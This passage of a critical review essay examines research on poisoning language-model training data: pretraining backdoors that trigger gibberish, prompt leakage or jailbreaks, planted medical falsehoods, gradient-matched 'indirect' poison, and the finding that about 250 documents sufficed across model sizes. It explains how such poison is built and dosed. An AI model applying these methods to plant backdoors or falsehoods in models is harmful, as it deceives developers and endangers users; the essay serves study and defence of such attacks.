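The team describes its dataset as roughly following the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 billion tokens, the dataset matches that ratio for a model of 5 billion parameters, so it is about right for the 4B and 7B models and far too large for the small ones. The 604M model was trained on eight times as much text as the ratio calls for, while the 7B model was trained on somewhat too little, and only about 5% as much as OLMo.

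As a result, the larger models were only slightly better than the small ones. A nearly twelvefold increase in parameters raised average accuracy by four points, whereas going from 1B to 7B in the original OLMo family raised it by seven. The short-trained 7B model averaged 51%, below even the original 1B model. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions with mostly four choices each, it scored 25%, which is what guessing would give.

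Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of capability small enough for their models to reasonably approximate fully trained ones. That seems fair for the gibberish attack, which hardly depends on capability, but it is much less convincing for comparisons between model sizes. If larger models are easier to poison because they are more capable, the effect would be hard to detect in this suite, since its models are nearly equal in capability.

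An advantage of training all five models on the same clean text and the same poison is that differences between them can't come from the amount of either. The design tests what happens when a bigger network is trained on the same data, but not the usual case, in which the dataset grows with the model. Souly and colleagues tested that case a year later.

Training every model to full length would have been far beyond the team's budget. The suite took about 40 pretraining runs, including the clean models. If a run's compute is roughly proportional to its parameters times its tokens, all 40 together used about two thirds as much compute as the single full-length run that produced the original 7B OLMo.

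The trend for context extraction also needs careful interpretation, and the wording again softened between versions. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote in a heading that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning, and suggested that larger models might have a stronger tendency to pick up malicious patterns. In the final version, they claim only that context extraction requires large models, and suggest that this may be because larger models follow instructions better.

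A replication suggests that even the narrower claim is too strong. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained four models of the newer OLMo 2 type, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments in the same 210-billion-token training run, one of which repeated the gibberish and context-extraction backdoors. The poison for these two backdoors totaled 235 million tokens, or about 0.11% of the data. They also briefly trained a half-finished model on one experiment's data at a time and found no sign that the experiments interfered with one another.

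Both backdoors worked. The main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, repeated significantly more of its prompt when the trigger was present. Context extraction succeeded even at 179 million parameters, although it had worked poorly in the earlier suite's 604M model. Much of this difference could come from how success was measured. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether the trigger increased leakage, whereas the earlier suite tested whether the trigger extracted more than handwritten requests did after SFT and DPO. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained their smallest model on more than 1,100 tokens per parameter. A small model can therefore learn to copy its prompt when it sees a trigger, but how well that behavior survives fine-tuning remains an open question. In both suites, the effects of the interventions generally grew with model size.

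### Filters and harmless test backdoors

Developers filter pretraining data mainly to remove duplicates, low-quality pages and toxic text. Zhang and colleagues added their poison to data that had already been filtered, and didn't test whether the poison would have survived filtering. They expect that most of the context extraction and belief manipulation documents would, since they are in ordinary English and lack the stray formatting that filters detect. A toxicity filter might catch some of the jailbreak documents, and a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish. Filtering also varies by source. Dolma's developers, for instance, didn't apply toxicity filtering to Wikipedia.

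These are reasonable guesses, but they make the suite's most striking result less alarming, because the attack that works at 0.001% is the one whose documents are easiest to recognise. For belief manipulation, I'd add removing duplicates to the plausible defences, because the same few thousand dialogues had to recur so often. How much it would help depends on how closely the copies matched. The team calls for proper tests of filtering at scale, and of whether existing methods for detecting backdoors in a finished model still work when the backdoor was introduced during pretraining.

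They also propose a way around their study's main weakness, which is that outsiders can't afford to train a model at commercial scale. Developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work at the end of post-training. The models would be full-sized and fully trained, and the backdoors would add almost nothing to the cost. Researchers could then test detection methods on the same models, knowing which backdoors they contained. Anwar and colleagues had suggested something similar, as had Google's technical report on PaLM 2.

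At least two groups of developers have since done this. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on an open suite of English and French models, describes two triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. Each poisoned sample appeared only once in training. Both triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the 1.5B model and more than 98% of the time in the 8B and 24B models. The 24B model is more than three times as large as the biggest one Zhang's team trained. Success rates rose with size, but the smallest model's rates were already so high that there was little room for a trend.

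*Apertus* (2025) reports a much smaller dose in an open multilingual model. Its developers wrote 50 conversations that teach benign behaviours and put each one into the pretraining corpus twice. They chose such a low number partly to avoid side effects and partly because nobody had studied poisoning at that scale. None of the conversations appear in post-training, so any planted behaviour in the finished model must come from those 100 pretraining documents and have survived post-training. The developers have released all 50 conversations, so anyone with a copy of the model can test whether the behaviours remain.

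## Two 2025 studies of poison that is hard to recognise: medical falsehoods and triggers absent from the data

In the 2024 suite, the trigger for every working backdoor appeared in many poisoned documents. A developer who found that a phrase made a model misbehave could therefore search the training data for that phrase and find the poison. Two 2025 studies used poisoned data that contained no such trigger. One planted medical falsehoods in fluent articles, with no trigger at all. The other taught models to respond to a secret prompt that appears nowhere in their training data.

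### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

Zhang and colleagues had planted false beliefs about things like printers and rivers, which are unlikely to harm anyone. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested whether planted falsehoods could make a model's answers dangerous to patients.

The team, based at New York University, altered the Pile, the older open corpus. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile holds more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write false articles, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers about both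 the targeted topics and other medical subjects. This spread is a new finding, because Zhang and colleagues had tested only rewordings of the comparisons they planted. One plausible reason is that an article about one drug or disease mentions many others.

The researchers then lowered the amount of poison to find the smallest dose with an effect. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, harmful content rose by 4.8%, a result Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, an article for the news site Futurism. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues also worked at this dose in the same quantity of text, but Zhang and colleagues had tested false beliefs only at 100 times the dose.

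The article's headline claims that such a dose compromises "the whole thing", which is far more than a 4.8% rise supports. The quoted figure could mean that harmful answers rose by 4.8 percentage points or by 4.8% of a clean model's rate, which would be a much smaller change. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but a clean model makes mistakes too. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives a p-value of 0.038 for the increase. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 26. This is weak evidence for the lowest of several doses, and Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset.

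The poison also made up far more than 0.001% of the training text about vaccines, because only a small part of the model's 100 billion training tokens concerned them. If vaccines are as common in the Pile as the average of the 60 topics, they appear in about 0.075% of its documents, and the false articles made up roughly 1% of the text on the subject.

For a planted falsehood, this local share may matter more than either the poison rate or the poison count. Any large corpus contains plenty of accurate text about vaccines that contradicts the poison, which is not the case for a backdoor's trigger. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) offers some support. It compared unsupported medical claims in released models' answers with the documents those models were trained on. In both OLMo and Alpaca, another open model, the share of documents supporting a claim tracked the models' answers better than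 the number of such documents did. This is only a correlation, because nobody had controlled how much misinformation went into the training data.

The study's implications for large models depend on whether the attack needs a fixed rate of poison or a fixed count. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes a fixed rate. If the attack needs a fixed count, 2,000 articles would be enough. The team didn't test the estimate on LLaMA 2, although a summary from NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, could give the impression that they had poisoned both it and GPT-4.

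### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, which isn't surprising for a narrow attack. If 2% of an exam's questions concern vaccines and the poison turns one in 20 of those answers from right to wrong, the total score falls by 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. Medical benchmarks are also mostly multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option from a list but still give a harmful answer to a patient's open question.

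*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes from such findings that benchmark scores can't serve as the main evidence of safety. Developers would instead have to check free-text answers on the subjects most likely to attract misinformation.

Alber and colleagues tried several ways to repair the poisoned models, including prompt engineering (rewording the instructions given to the model) and instruction tuning, but TechSpot reports that these didn't work. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT, so this is some evidence that planted falsehoods persist through the first stage of post-training. We can infer little from it about whether they would also persist through DPO or reinforcement learning.

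The team had more success checking the model's answers after it had written them. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the relations claimed between them with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one between a drug and the disease it treats. If the graph doesn't support a claim, the program flags it. NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of harmful passages from poisoned models. The program works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

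Like ASR, sensitivity can mislead on its own, because a program that flagged every sentence would score 100%. The check also depends on the graph being right and up to date. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a curated database of medical literature, contains treatments that better evidence has since overturned, and a new treatment might be missing from the graph. Still, the method doesn't require anyone to find the poison or know which topic an attacker chose.

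### Teaching a response without showing it

The false vaccine articles were fluent, but they stated the falsehoods openly. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in June 2025) instead uses poisoned texts that are nonsense to a human reader and don't state what the model will learn. The researchers call this indirect data poisoning.

The researchers began with a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens. They then looked for other texts that would have the same effect on the network as training on this pair. If the pair itself were in the training data, a developer could block it by preventing the model from repeating sequences it was trained on.

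At each step of pretraining, the direction in which the parameters change comes from the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the probability of the training text. Different texts can call for similar changes. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the change that training on the secret pair would make, then searched for a set of texts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ whose combined effect pointed the same way:

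$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \cos\left(g_{\text{secret}},\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\right)$$

Here $g_{\text{secret}}$ is the change the secret pair would make to the network's parameters, $g(x_i)$ is the change from one poisoned text, and the cosine measures how closely the directions of the two changes match. Suppose a network has only three parameters and the secret pair would change them by +2, −1 and 0. A text that changed them by +4, −2 and 0 would have a cosine of 1, the maximum, while a text that changed only the third parameter would have a cosine of 0.

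The search is difficult because words, unlike numbers, cannot be adjusted by small amounts. The researchers therefore treated each position in a text as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, adjusted the weights, and drew real tokens from the adjusted mixtures. They then scattered copies of the texts through the training data.

They tested the poison by training new models from scratch, with different random initial parameters from those of the model they had used to design it. The suite has models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion, which is a short run for its size at about seven tokens per parameter.

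### How the secret was detected

The measure of success is looser than ASR. Its main form, top-20 accuracy, is the share of the secret response's tokens that are among the model's 20 most probable next tokens, whether or not the model writes them.

The advantage is that the probability of a false positive can be calculated exactly. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, and the researchers chose the response at random. A model that never trained on the poison therefore has a 20 in 49,136 chance of a hit on each token, or about 1 in 2,500. For $n$ response tokens, the probability of getting at least $T$ hits by luck is

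$$p = \sum_{k=T}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With a five-token response, a single hit gives a p-value of 0.002, two hits give about 2 in a million, and five hits give about 1 in $10^{17}$. Tiny p-values are therefore easy to get. They measure confidence that the model trained on the poison, rather than the strength of the backdoor. For example, if every token of the response ranked 15th, the p-value would be tiny, but the model would almost never write the response.

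At a poison rate of 0.003%, the 360M model reached p-values as low as $10^{-14}$ on four one-token responses, roughly the value the formula gives when all four are hits. A simpler method, which inserted pairs of tokens from the prompt and response into otherwise random text, did no better than $10^{-4}$. Putting the secret directly into the data worked best. In the 1.4B model, four responses of five tokens each gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. One test on a single secret still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%.

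The researchers also tried ordinary prompts, random characters and other strings of random tokens, but only the secret prompt produced the secret response. Benchmark scores barely changed. On the easier half of ARC, a school science test, the clean 1.4B model scored 64.4% and the poisoned ones scored between 63.5% and 64.4%. Some of the other benchmarks were too hard for the models to reveal any damage. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the clean and poisoned models all scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

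### The amount of poison and the size of the model

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether the rate or the amount of poison mattered by keeping the number of poisoned tokens fixed and adding clean text. They used the 360M model and one five-token response.

| Training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.003% | 150,000 | 25% |
| 10 billion | 0.0015% | 150,000 | 25% |
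| 20 billion | 0.00075% | 150,000 | 20% |

Quadrupling the clean text hardly weakened the effect. The researchers conclude that the attack needs a critical mass of poison, which they put at around 120,000 tokens, although their rates and dataset sizes give 150,000. The result agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding for gibberish backdoors, but the table doesn't establish a threshold, because it contains no run with less poison in the same amount of text. The accuracies are also low, and one hit in five tokens counts as 20%, so the test had little room to show a decline.

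Bouaziz and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the poison. In a separate test with five-token responses and a poison rate of 0.003%, top-20 accuracy was 20% at 135M, 80% at 360M and 100% at 1.4B. The 135M and 360M models can be compared fairly because both trained on 5 billion tokens. But the 1.4B model trained on twice as much text, so at the same rate it received twice as much poison, and the team itself says that the amount of poison matters, rather than the rate.

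The size of the model used to design the poison also matters. Against a 135M model, poison designed with another 135M model gave a p-value of about $10^{-3}$, while poison designed with the 1.4B model gave about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. If the team matched the designing model to the target in the main size comparison, as seems likely, the larger targets also received better-made poison. The figures are also noisy. The 360M model scored 80% in one test and 25% in the other, at the same poison rate, dataset size and response length. The trend with size may be real, but three model sizes, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, are weak evidence that it extends to commercial models.

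### Proving that a model trained on a dataset

The poisoning in *Winter Soldier* is meant as a defence. A publisher who suspects that a company has trained on its data usually can't see the company's training set. Membership inference, an existing way to judge from a model's output whether a given text was in its training data, does little better than chance on large language models, as Bouaziz and colleagues note. They propose that the publisher add poisoned texts to a dataset before releasing it, keep the prompt secret, and later try it on the suspected model.

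The exact p-value is valuable because a false accusation would be serious. The test also needs only the model's most probable tokens at each step, which some commercial services provide, whereas the earlier methods in the comparison require its full probabilities. On the 1.4B model, the best of those methods reached a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$, compared with $10^{-55}$ for the indirect poison.

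A positive result shows that a model trained on the poisoned texts, but not necessarily that it trained on the publisher's dataset. Detection worked just as well when the team moved the poison into a different dataset of the same size. This robustness is useful if a company mixes data from many sources, but the company could reply that it got copies of the poisoned texts elsewhere.

Another difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens in different ways. When the target model used Llama 3's tokenizer instead of the one used to design the poison, top-20 accuracy still averaged 59% across two training runs. But the secret was no longer a random draw from the target's vocabulary, so the exact p-value didn't apply. The method also can't protect data that is already public.

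Only one experiment tests persistence. After pretraining, the team trained the models on another billion tokens of clean text, and top-20 accuracy stayed at 20%, 80% and 100% for the three sizes. But this text came from the same corpus as the pretraining data, so the experiment is closer to slightly longer pretraining than to the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers leave post-training for future work, which is a serious gap for a publisher because nearly all the models that companies sell have been post-trained.

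### Hidden from a search, but not from a filter

*Winter Soldier* claims in its introduction that the secret shares no sequence of tokens with the poison. This isn't quite true of the sample of poison printed in its appendix, which repeats short fragments of the response at the end of the secret sequence. Neither the full response nor the long prompt appears in the sample. Searching the data for the prompt would find nothing, but searching for pieces of the response might find some of the poison.

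But a developer could remove these texts without knowing the secret. A standard quality classifier for web text marked all of them as low quality. The researchers say that a perplexity filter would work too, and report an average perplexity of 8.6. This figure is probably the logarithm of the perplexity, which would make the actual perplexity about 5,400. That is much more plausible for a jumble of words, since a perplexity of 8.6 would be typical of fluent prose and the filter would miss it. The researchers did not try to disguise the texts and leave that to later work.

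The false medical articles, by contrast, read like ordinary prose, so a filter for gibberish would be unlikely to reject them, but a fact-checker could recognise their claims as false. Neither team tried to make text that reads well and also teaches a model something it doesn't state, which would be much harder to catch. Both teams also put their poison straight into the training set, so neither study shows how much of it would have survived a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

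## The 2025 suite: 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested

The amount of poison that would have to get past a developer's filters depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Bouaziz and colleagues had found that a fixed amount of poison lost little of its effect when they quadrupled the clean text around it, but they tested this in only one model, with 360 million parameters. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported a much larger test, for which they pretrained 72 models.

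The models have 600M, 2B, 7B or 13B parameters. The researchers trained models of each size on the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained separate 600M and 2B models on half and on double that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

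| Parameters | Dataset | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | half | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600M | standard | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600M | double | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2B | half | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2B | standard | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2B | double | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7B | standard | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13B | standard | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

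The rates are based on an average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents contain 420,000 poisoned tokens. That is about one token in 620,000 of the 13B model's training data. If the attack required a fixed rate, and 250 documents were just enough for the standard 600M model, poisoning the 13B model would take about 5,400 documents.

### Why the researchers chose gibberish

The backdoor was one that Zhang and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. Researchers can measure this behaviour without fine-tuning the model first.

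A jailbreak backdoor couldn't be measured during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to refuse anything, so it will continue a harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. The backdoor would make no visible difference until safety training had taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues would have had to finish every run and fine-tune the model before testing it, which would have given them only one reading per model. With a backdoor that produces gibberish, they could test each model repeatedly during training and see when the backdoor appeared.

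For each test, the model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text that the researchers had kept out of its training data, once with the trigger added and once without. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by 50, the point at which the text is noticeably degraded.

This measure detects a backdoor well but is less informative about how often the backdoor works. A rise of 240 could come from moderate disorder in all 300 continuations or from pure noise in some of them. The percentage of gibberish answers, which Zhang and colleagues reported, would distinguish these cases.

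The comparison is also between two prompts to the same model, and the suite has no matching unpoisoned models. An unfamiliar string might disrupt any weak model's output, so perplexity could rise without a backdoor. Something like this seems to have happened early in the training of the 600M models. According to Anthropic's published chart descriptions, triggered perplexity in these models began at about 200 to 350 and then fell, well before the backdoor took hold. In the runs with 100 poisoned documents, the trigger had little effect by the end of training, so the large late rises in the other runs must come from the additional poisoned documents.

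### Results at each size

The attack failed with 100 documents in every configuration. With 250 or 500 documents it succeeded at all four sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's chart descriptions give approximate values for the standard models with 250 documents. The third column below shows how many poisoned documents the model had seen when the backdoor appeared, calculated from the point in training.

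| Parameters | Backdoor appears | Poisoned documents seen | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 75% of the way through | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2B | 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7B and 13B | 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The 600M model was the hardest to poison even though it saw the least clean text, the opposite of what would be expected if dilution weakened the attack. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared. The backdoor appeared at every size after 20 to 25% of training, or 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the final rises were all between about 355 and 460, slightly higher in the two smaller models.

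I wouldn't read much into the remaining differences between sizes, because results vary between seeds and the chart descriptions don't fully agree. In one, the standard 2B model's perplexity rises by 410 to 520, while in another its total perplexity on triggered prompts is only 200 to 320. The rise can't be larger than the total, so at least one of these readings is wrong.

The timing is more consistent than the final values. A model has seen about 125 poisoned documents a quarter of the way through a 500-document run, and halfway through a 250-document run. At 7B and 13B, models in both kinds of run began to produce gibberish at nearly the same count, between 100 and 150 documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that a backdoor becomes effective once the model has seen enough poisoned documents, regardless of their share of the training data.

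### What 250 does and doesn't measure

The researchers chose three amounts of poisoned documents in advance, and 250 is the middle one. The minimum for this attack is between 100 and 250 documents, and the training curves suggest that it's well below 250 for most of the models, though the margin was smaller for the 600M model. If the larger models began producing gibberish after 100 to 150 poisoned documents, 200 would probably have been enough, and the runs with 100 may have fallen just short.

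The curves are only a rough guide to the minimum number of poisoned documents, because a model that has seen 150 halfway through training is in a different state from one that has seen 150 by the end. More runs at 125, 150 and 200 documents would be needed to tell whether the minimum changes with model size. If it were 130 at one size and 190 at another, the attack would still fail on both models with 100 documents and succeed on both with 250. The final results would then look constant even though one model needed nearly 50% more poisoned documents.

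It's also unclear whether the dose should be measured in documents or tokens. The poisoned documents in every run were made the same way and had the same average length, so the two counts always rose together. The successful dose of 250 documents could equally be described as 420,000 tokens. The results don't show what would happen with 250 much shorter documents.

### Could better learning be hiding dilution?

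In the main comparison, model size and dataset size increase together, so the 13B model trains on almost 22 times as much clean text as the standard 600M model. If larger models' better learning offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text, the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant even though both effects mattered.

To see what the results can establish, suppose that the number of poisoned documents needed, $N$, depends on the training tokens $D$ and the parameters $P$ like this:

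$$N \propto \frac{D^{a}}{P^{b}}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of dilution and $b$ is larger models' advantage in learning the backdoor. Chinchilla-optimal training makes $D$ proportional to $P$, so $N \propto P^{\,a-b}$. A constant $N$ therefore implies that $a$ and $b$ are about equal, though both could be zero or both could be one half.

The difference matters for real models, which often train on much more text. The original 7B OLMo, for example, trained on nearly 18 times as much text as the 7B model in this suite. If $a$ is zero, the extra text gives no protection, but if $a$ is one half, an attack on OLMo would need about four times as many documents, or roughly 1,000 instead of 250.

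The half and double runs test this directly because they change the amount of text but not the number of parameters. The double run has four times as much clean text as the half run, so the attack would need four times as many documents with a fixed rate ($a = 1$) and twice as many with $a = 1/2$. In Anthropic's charts, the gibberish appears after about 150 to 250 documents in all three versions of the 600M model, and after about 100 to 200 in all three versions of the 2B model.

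This is strong evidence against a fixed rate, and it makes even a doubling look unlikely. A weaker effect is still possible. With $a = 0.1$, the number of poisoned documents needed would rise by only 15% across the fourfold range, which is too little to detect in windows this wide.

The 7B and 13B models have no half or double runs, but the runs with different amounts of poison are a partial substitute. By the time a 13B model has seen 125 poisoned documents, it has read about 130 billion tokens in a 250-document run but only 65 billion in a 500-document run. The backdoor appears after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both, so twice as much clean text made little difference to the largest model either.

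The suite also allows one comparison between model sizes at almost the same amount of data. The 600M model on double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model on half data was trained on 20 billion. The backdoor seems to have appeared slightly sooner in the 2B model, which hints that larger models learn backdoors slightly faster, but the ranges overlap.

*Hubble* (2025) is a suite of 1B and 8B models for studying memorisation, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into the data. The models memorised the same inserted text less well when it was part of the larger dataset. A fivefold increase in text was therefore enough to show dilution of memorised text, which suggests that the fourfold increase from the half to the double runs was not too small to reveal dilution. This makes the lack of a clear effect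 in those runs more informative.

Half and double runs at 13B would test dilution over a wider range at the size that matters most, but they would nearly triple the suite's total training compute. This estimate assumes that compute grows with parameters times tokens, in which case the nine 13B runs already account for about 72% of the compute used for all 72 models.

Souly and colleagues see the possible trade-off as a further reason for concern. They argue that if clean text weakens the poison even slightly, larger models must be more susceptible to it, because otherwise the same number of documents wouldn't keep working. The inference is valid, but the suite doesn't establish that clean text weakens the poison. Souly and colleagues also write that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger datasets give attackers more opportunities to insert documents. The experiment didn't measure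 those opportunities.

### Why more clean text might not help

In a Hacker News discussion titled *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, one reader attributed the result to the rarity of the trigger in clean text. Training on clean text still changes the parameters that store the backdoor, though. If the 250 documents were spread evenly, the standard 600M model would read about 48 million tokens between one poisoned document and the next, and the 13B model would read about a billion. Whatever the 13B model learned from each poisoned document must have largely survived until the next one.

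The *Hubble* models, by contrast, could forget sensitive text once it stopped appearing in their training data. This difference may arise because a model must remember many specific words to reproduce a passage, while a gibberish backdoor only requires it to recognise one string and produce nonsense. If so, a backdoor that requires a more exact response might be more vulnerable to dilution.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, look for a mathematical explanation. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts data points into two classes. An attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance $\alpha$ in a chosen direction and gives them the wrong label. The shift plays the role of the trigger, and a larger $\alpha$ means a more conspicuous one. The strength needed for a successful attack depends on whether the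 neuron can adapt the feature it detects to the training data:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed feature)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned feature)}.$$

If the attacker has only a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong when the feature is fixed, but only about three times as strong when the neuron learns it. Learning the feature helps the attacker because training can turn it into a detector for the trigger. Large neural networks learn their own features, so estimates based on fixed features would make these networks look safer than they are. Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for feature learning in small networks trained on standard image datasets.

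This may help explain why such small doses work, but I don't think it explains why the same number of documents works at every model size tested. The formulas depend on the share of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples, and that share falls by a factor of almost 22 between the standard 600M model and the 13B model. Even with learned features, the 13B model should have needed a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

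The theory could still be consistent with this if the trigger was much stronger than necessary at every size, which is plausible for a string that clean text hardly ever contains. But in that case, 250 documents would no longer be enough for some larger dataset.

### How others used the result

The announcements differed in how far they generalised the finding. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* limits it to "every model we tested" and says the institute published the finding to encourage developers to protect their models. A summary from Oxford, where two of the Souly et al. researchers work, says the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic's account includes caveats about scale and harmful behaviours.

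Anthropic also defends the decision to publish, arguing that developers who check for poisoning gain more from knowing about the risk than attackers do. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

Much of the public discussion left out the experiment's limits. In Fortune's AI newsletter, Nolan (2025) wrote that "even the biggest AI models" can be poisoned with a few hundred documents, although the largest model in the suite had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley gives the largest model's size as "over 13 billion" and argues that developers need better records of where their data comes from. He adds that poisoned data can't be filtered out later. The experiment provides no evidence on this, because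 the researchers put the documents straight into the training set and didn't test any filters.

Two of the study's researchers, Mavroudis and Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, described the number needed as "around 250" in comments quoted by The Independent, but 250 was the middle of the three amounts tested, not a measured threshold. Other research has since adopted the figure as an assumption. Graf and colleagues, for instance, use it to estimate the cost of poisoning a pretraining corpus. This is reasonable for a gibberish backdoor in a model like those in the suite, but other attacks may need far more documents.

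*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) more cautiously treats the result as making the poisoning of training data more plausible, but warns that a backdoor that produces gibberish is very different from one that steals data. It also notes that the tested models are much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, so they haven't demonstrated an attack on a finished assistant.

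### Later tests with other behaviours

None of the closest follow-up experiments is a direct replication, because each changes the planted behaviour, the training stage or both. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make an agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge, gives the clearest support for measuring poison by the number of examples. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A backdoor counted as installed if its ASR was at least 90%.

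No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, although 750 would be almost half of the smallest dataset. Success became common from about 1,000. It showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, at least over a fourfold range of clean data. It also shows that the number needed depends on the attack, since 250 examples would not have been enough here.

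*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports another fine-tuning experiment, in which far fewer poisoned examples were enough. It used LoRA, a close relative of the QLoRA method in Bowen and colleagues' experiments. A 1.5B model needed 23 poisoned examples for an ASR above 90%, while a 7B model needed at most 15. This fits the idea that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, the effect that could offset dilution in pretraining, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

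*ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent effect of size in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests worked 72 to 82% of the time at 8B and 12B with two kinds of trigger, but was weak at 4B and below. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked almost every time at 1B and 4B, and was also strong at 7B, 12B and 70B. But it worked only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to the refusal backdoor. Attempts to change the sentiment of a model's answers succeeded at four sizes and failed completely at 7B and 70B.

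The closest later test in pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command, and measured it after full post-training. As in the 2025 suite, each model's dataset was matched to its size, with 15 billion tokens for the 0.6B model, 40 billion for 1.7B and 100 billion for 4B.

With 250 poisoned documents, the ASR was 0% at all three sizes, even though the researchers drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. With 50,000 documents, the ASR after post-training was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B, but each figure comes from a single run. In the team's main experiments, which used more poison and three seeds, results at 1.7B ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% with the same kind of trigger. The low figure at 4B could therefore be due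 to chance.

These results don't contradict the finding for gibberish, since Hu and colleagues changed the behaviour and added post-training at the same time. With 250 documents, the ASR was already zero after SFT. Before SFT, the models hadn't learned the chat format used in the test, so a low score at that stage wouldn't show that the backdoor was absent. The models may never have learned the behaviour from so few documents, or SFT may have removed it. Applying the same post-training to a model with a 250-document gibberish backdoor would help separate these explanations.

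## What determines the number needed: tests of poison rate, timing and clean training

The figure of 250 documents comes from one attack under one training recipe. To find out what raises or lowers the number, Souly and colleagues ran smaller experiments that varied the mix of poison and clean data, the timing of the poison and the training settings. Pretraining from scratch was too expensive for this, so they resumed training a half-finished model and fine-tuned some finished ones.

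### Resuming a half-trained model

The half-finished model was Pythia 6.9B, part of an open suite from the research group EleutherAI. The developers released copies saved throughout pretraining, along with the training code and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Anyone can therefore resume training from any of these copies under nearly the original conditions.

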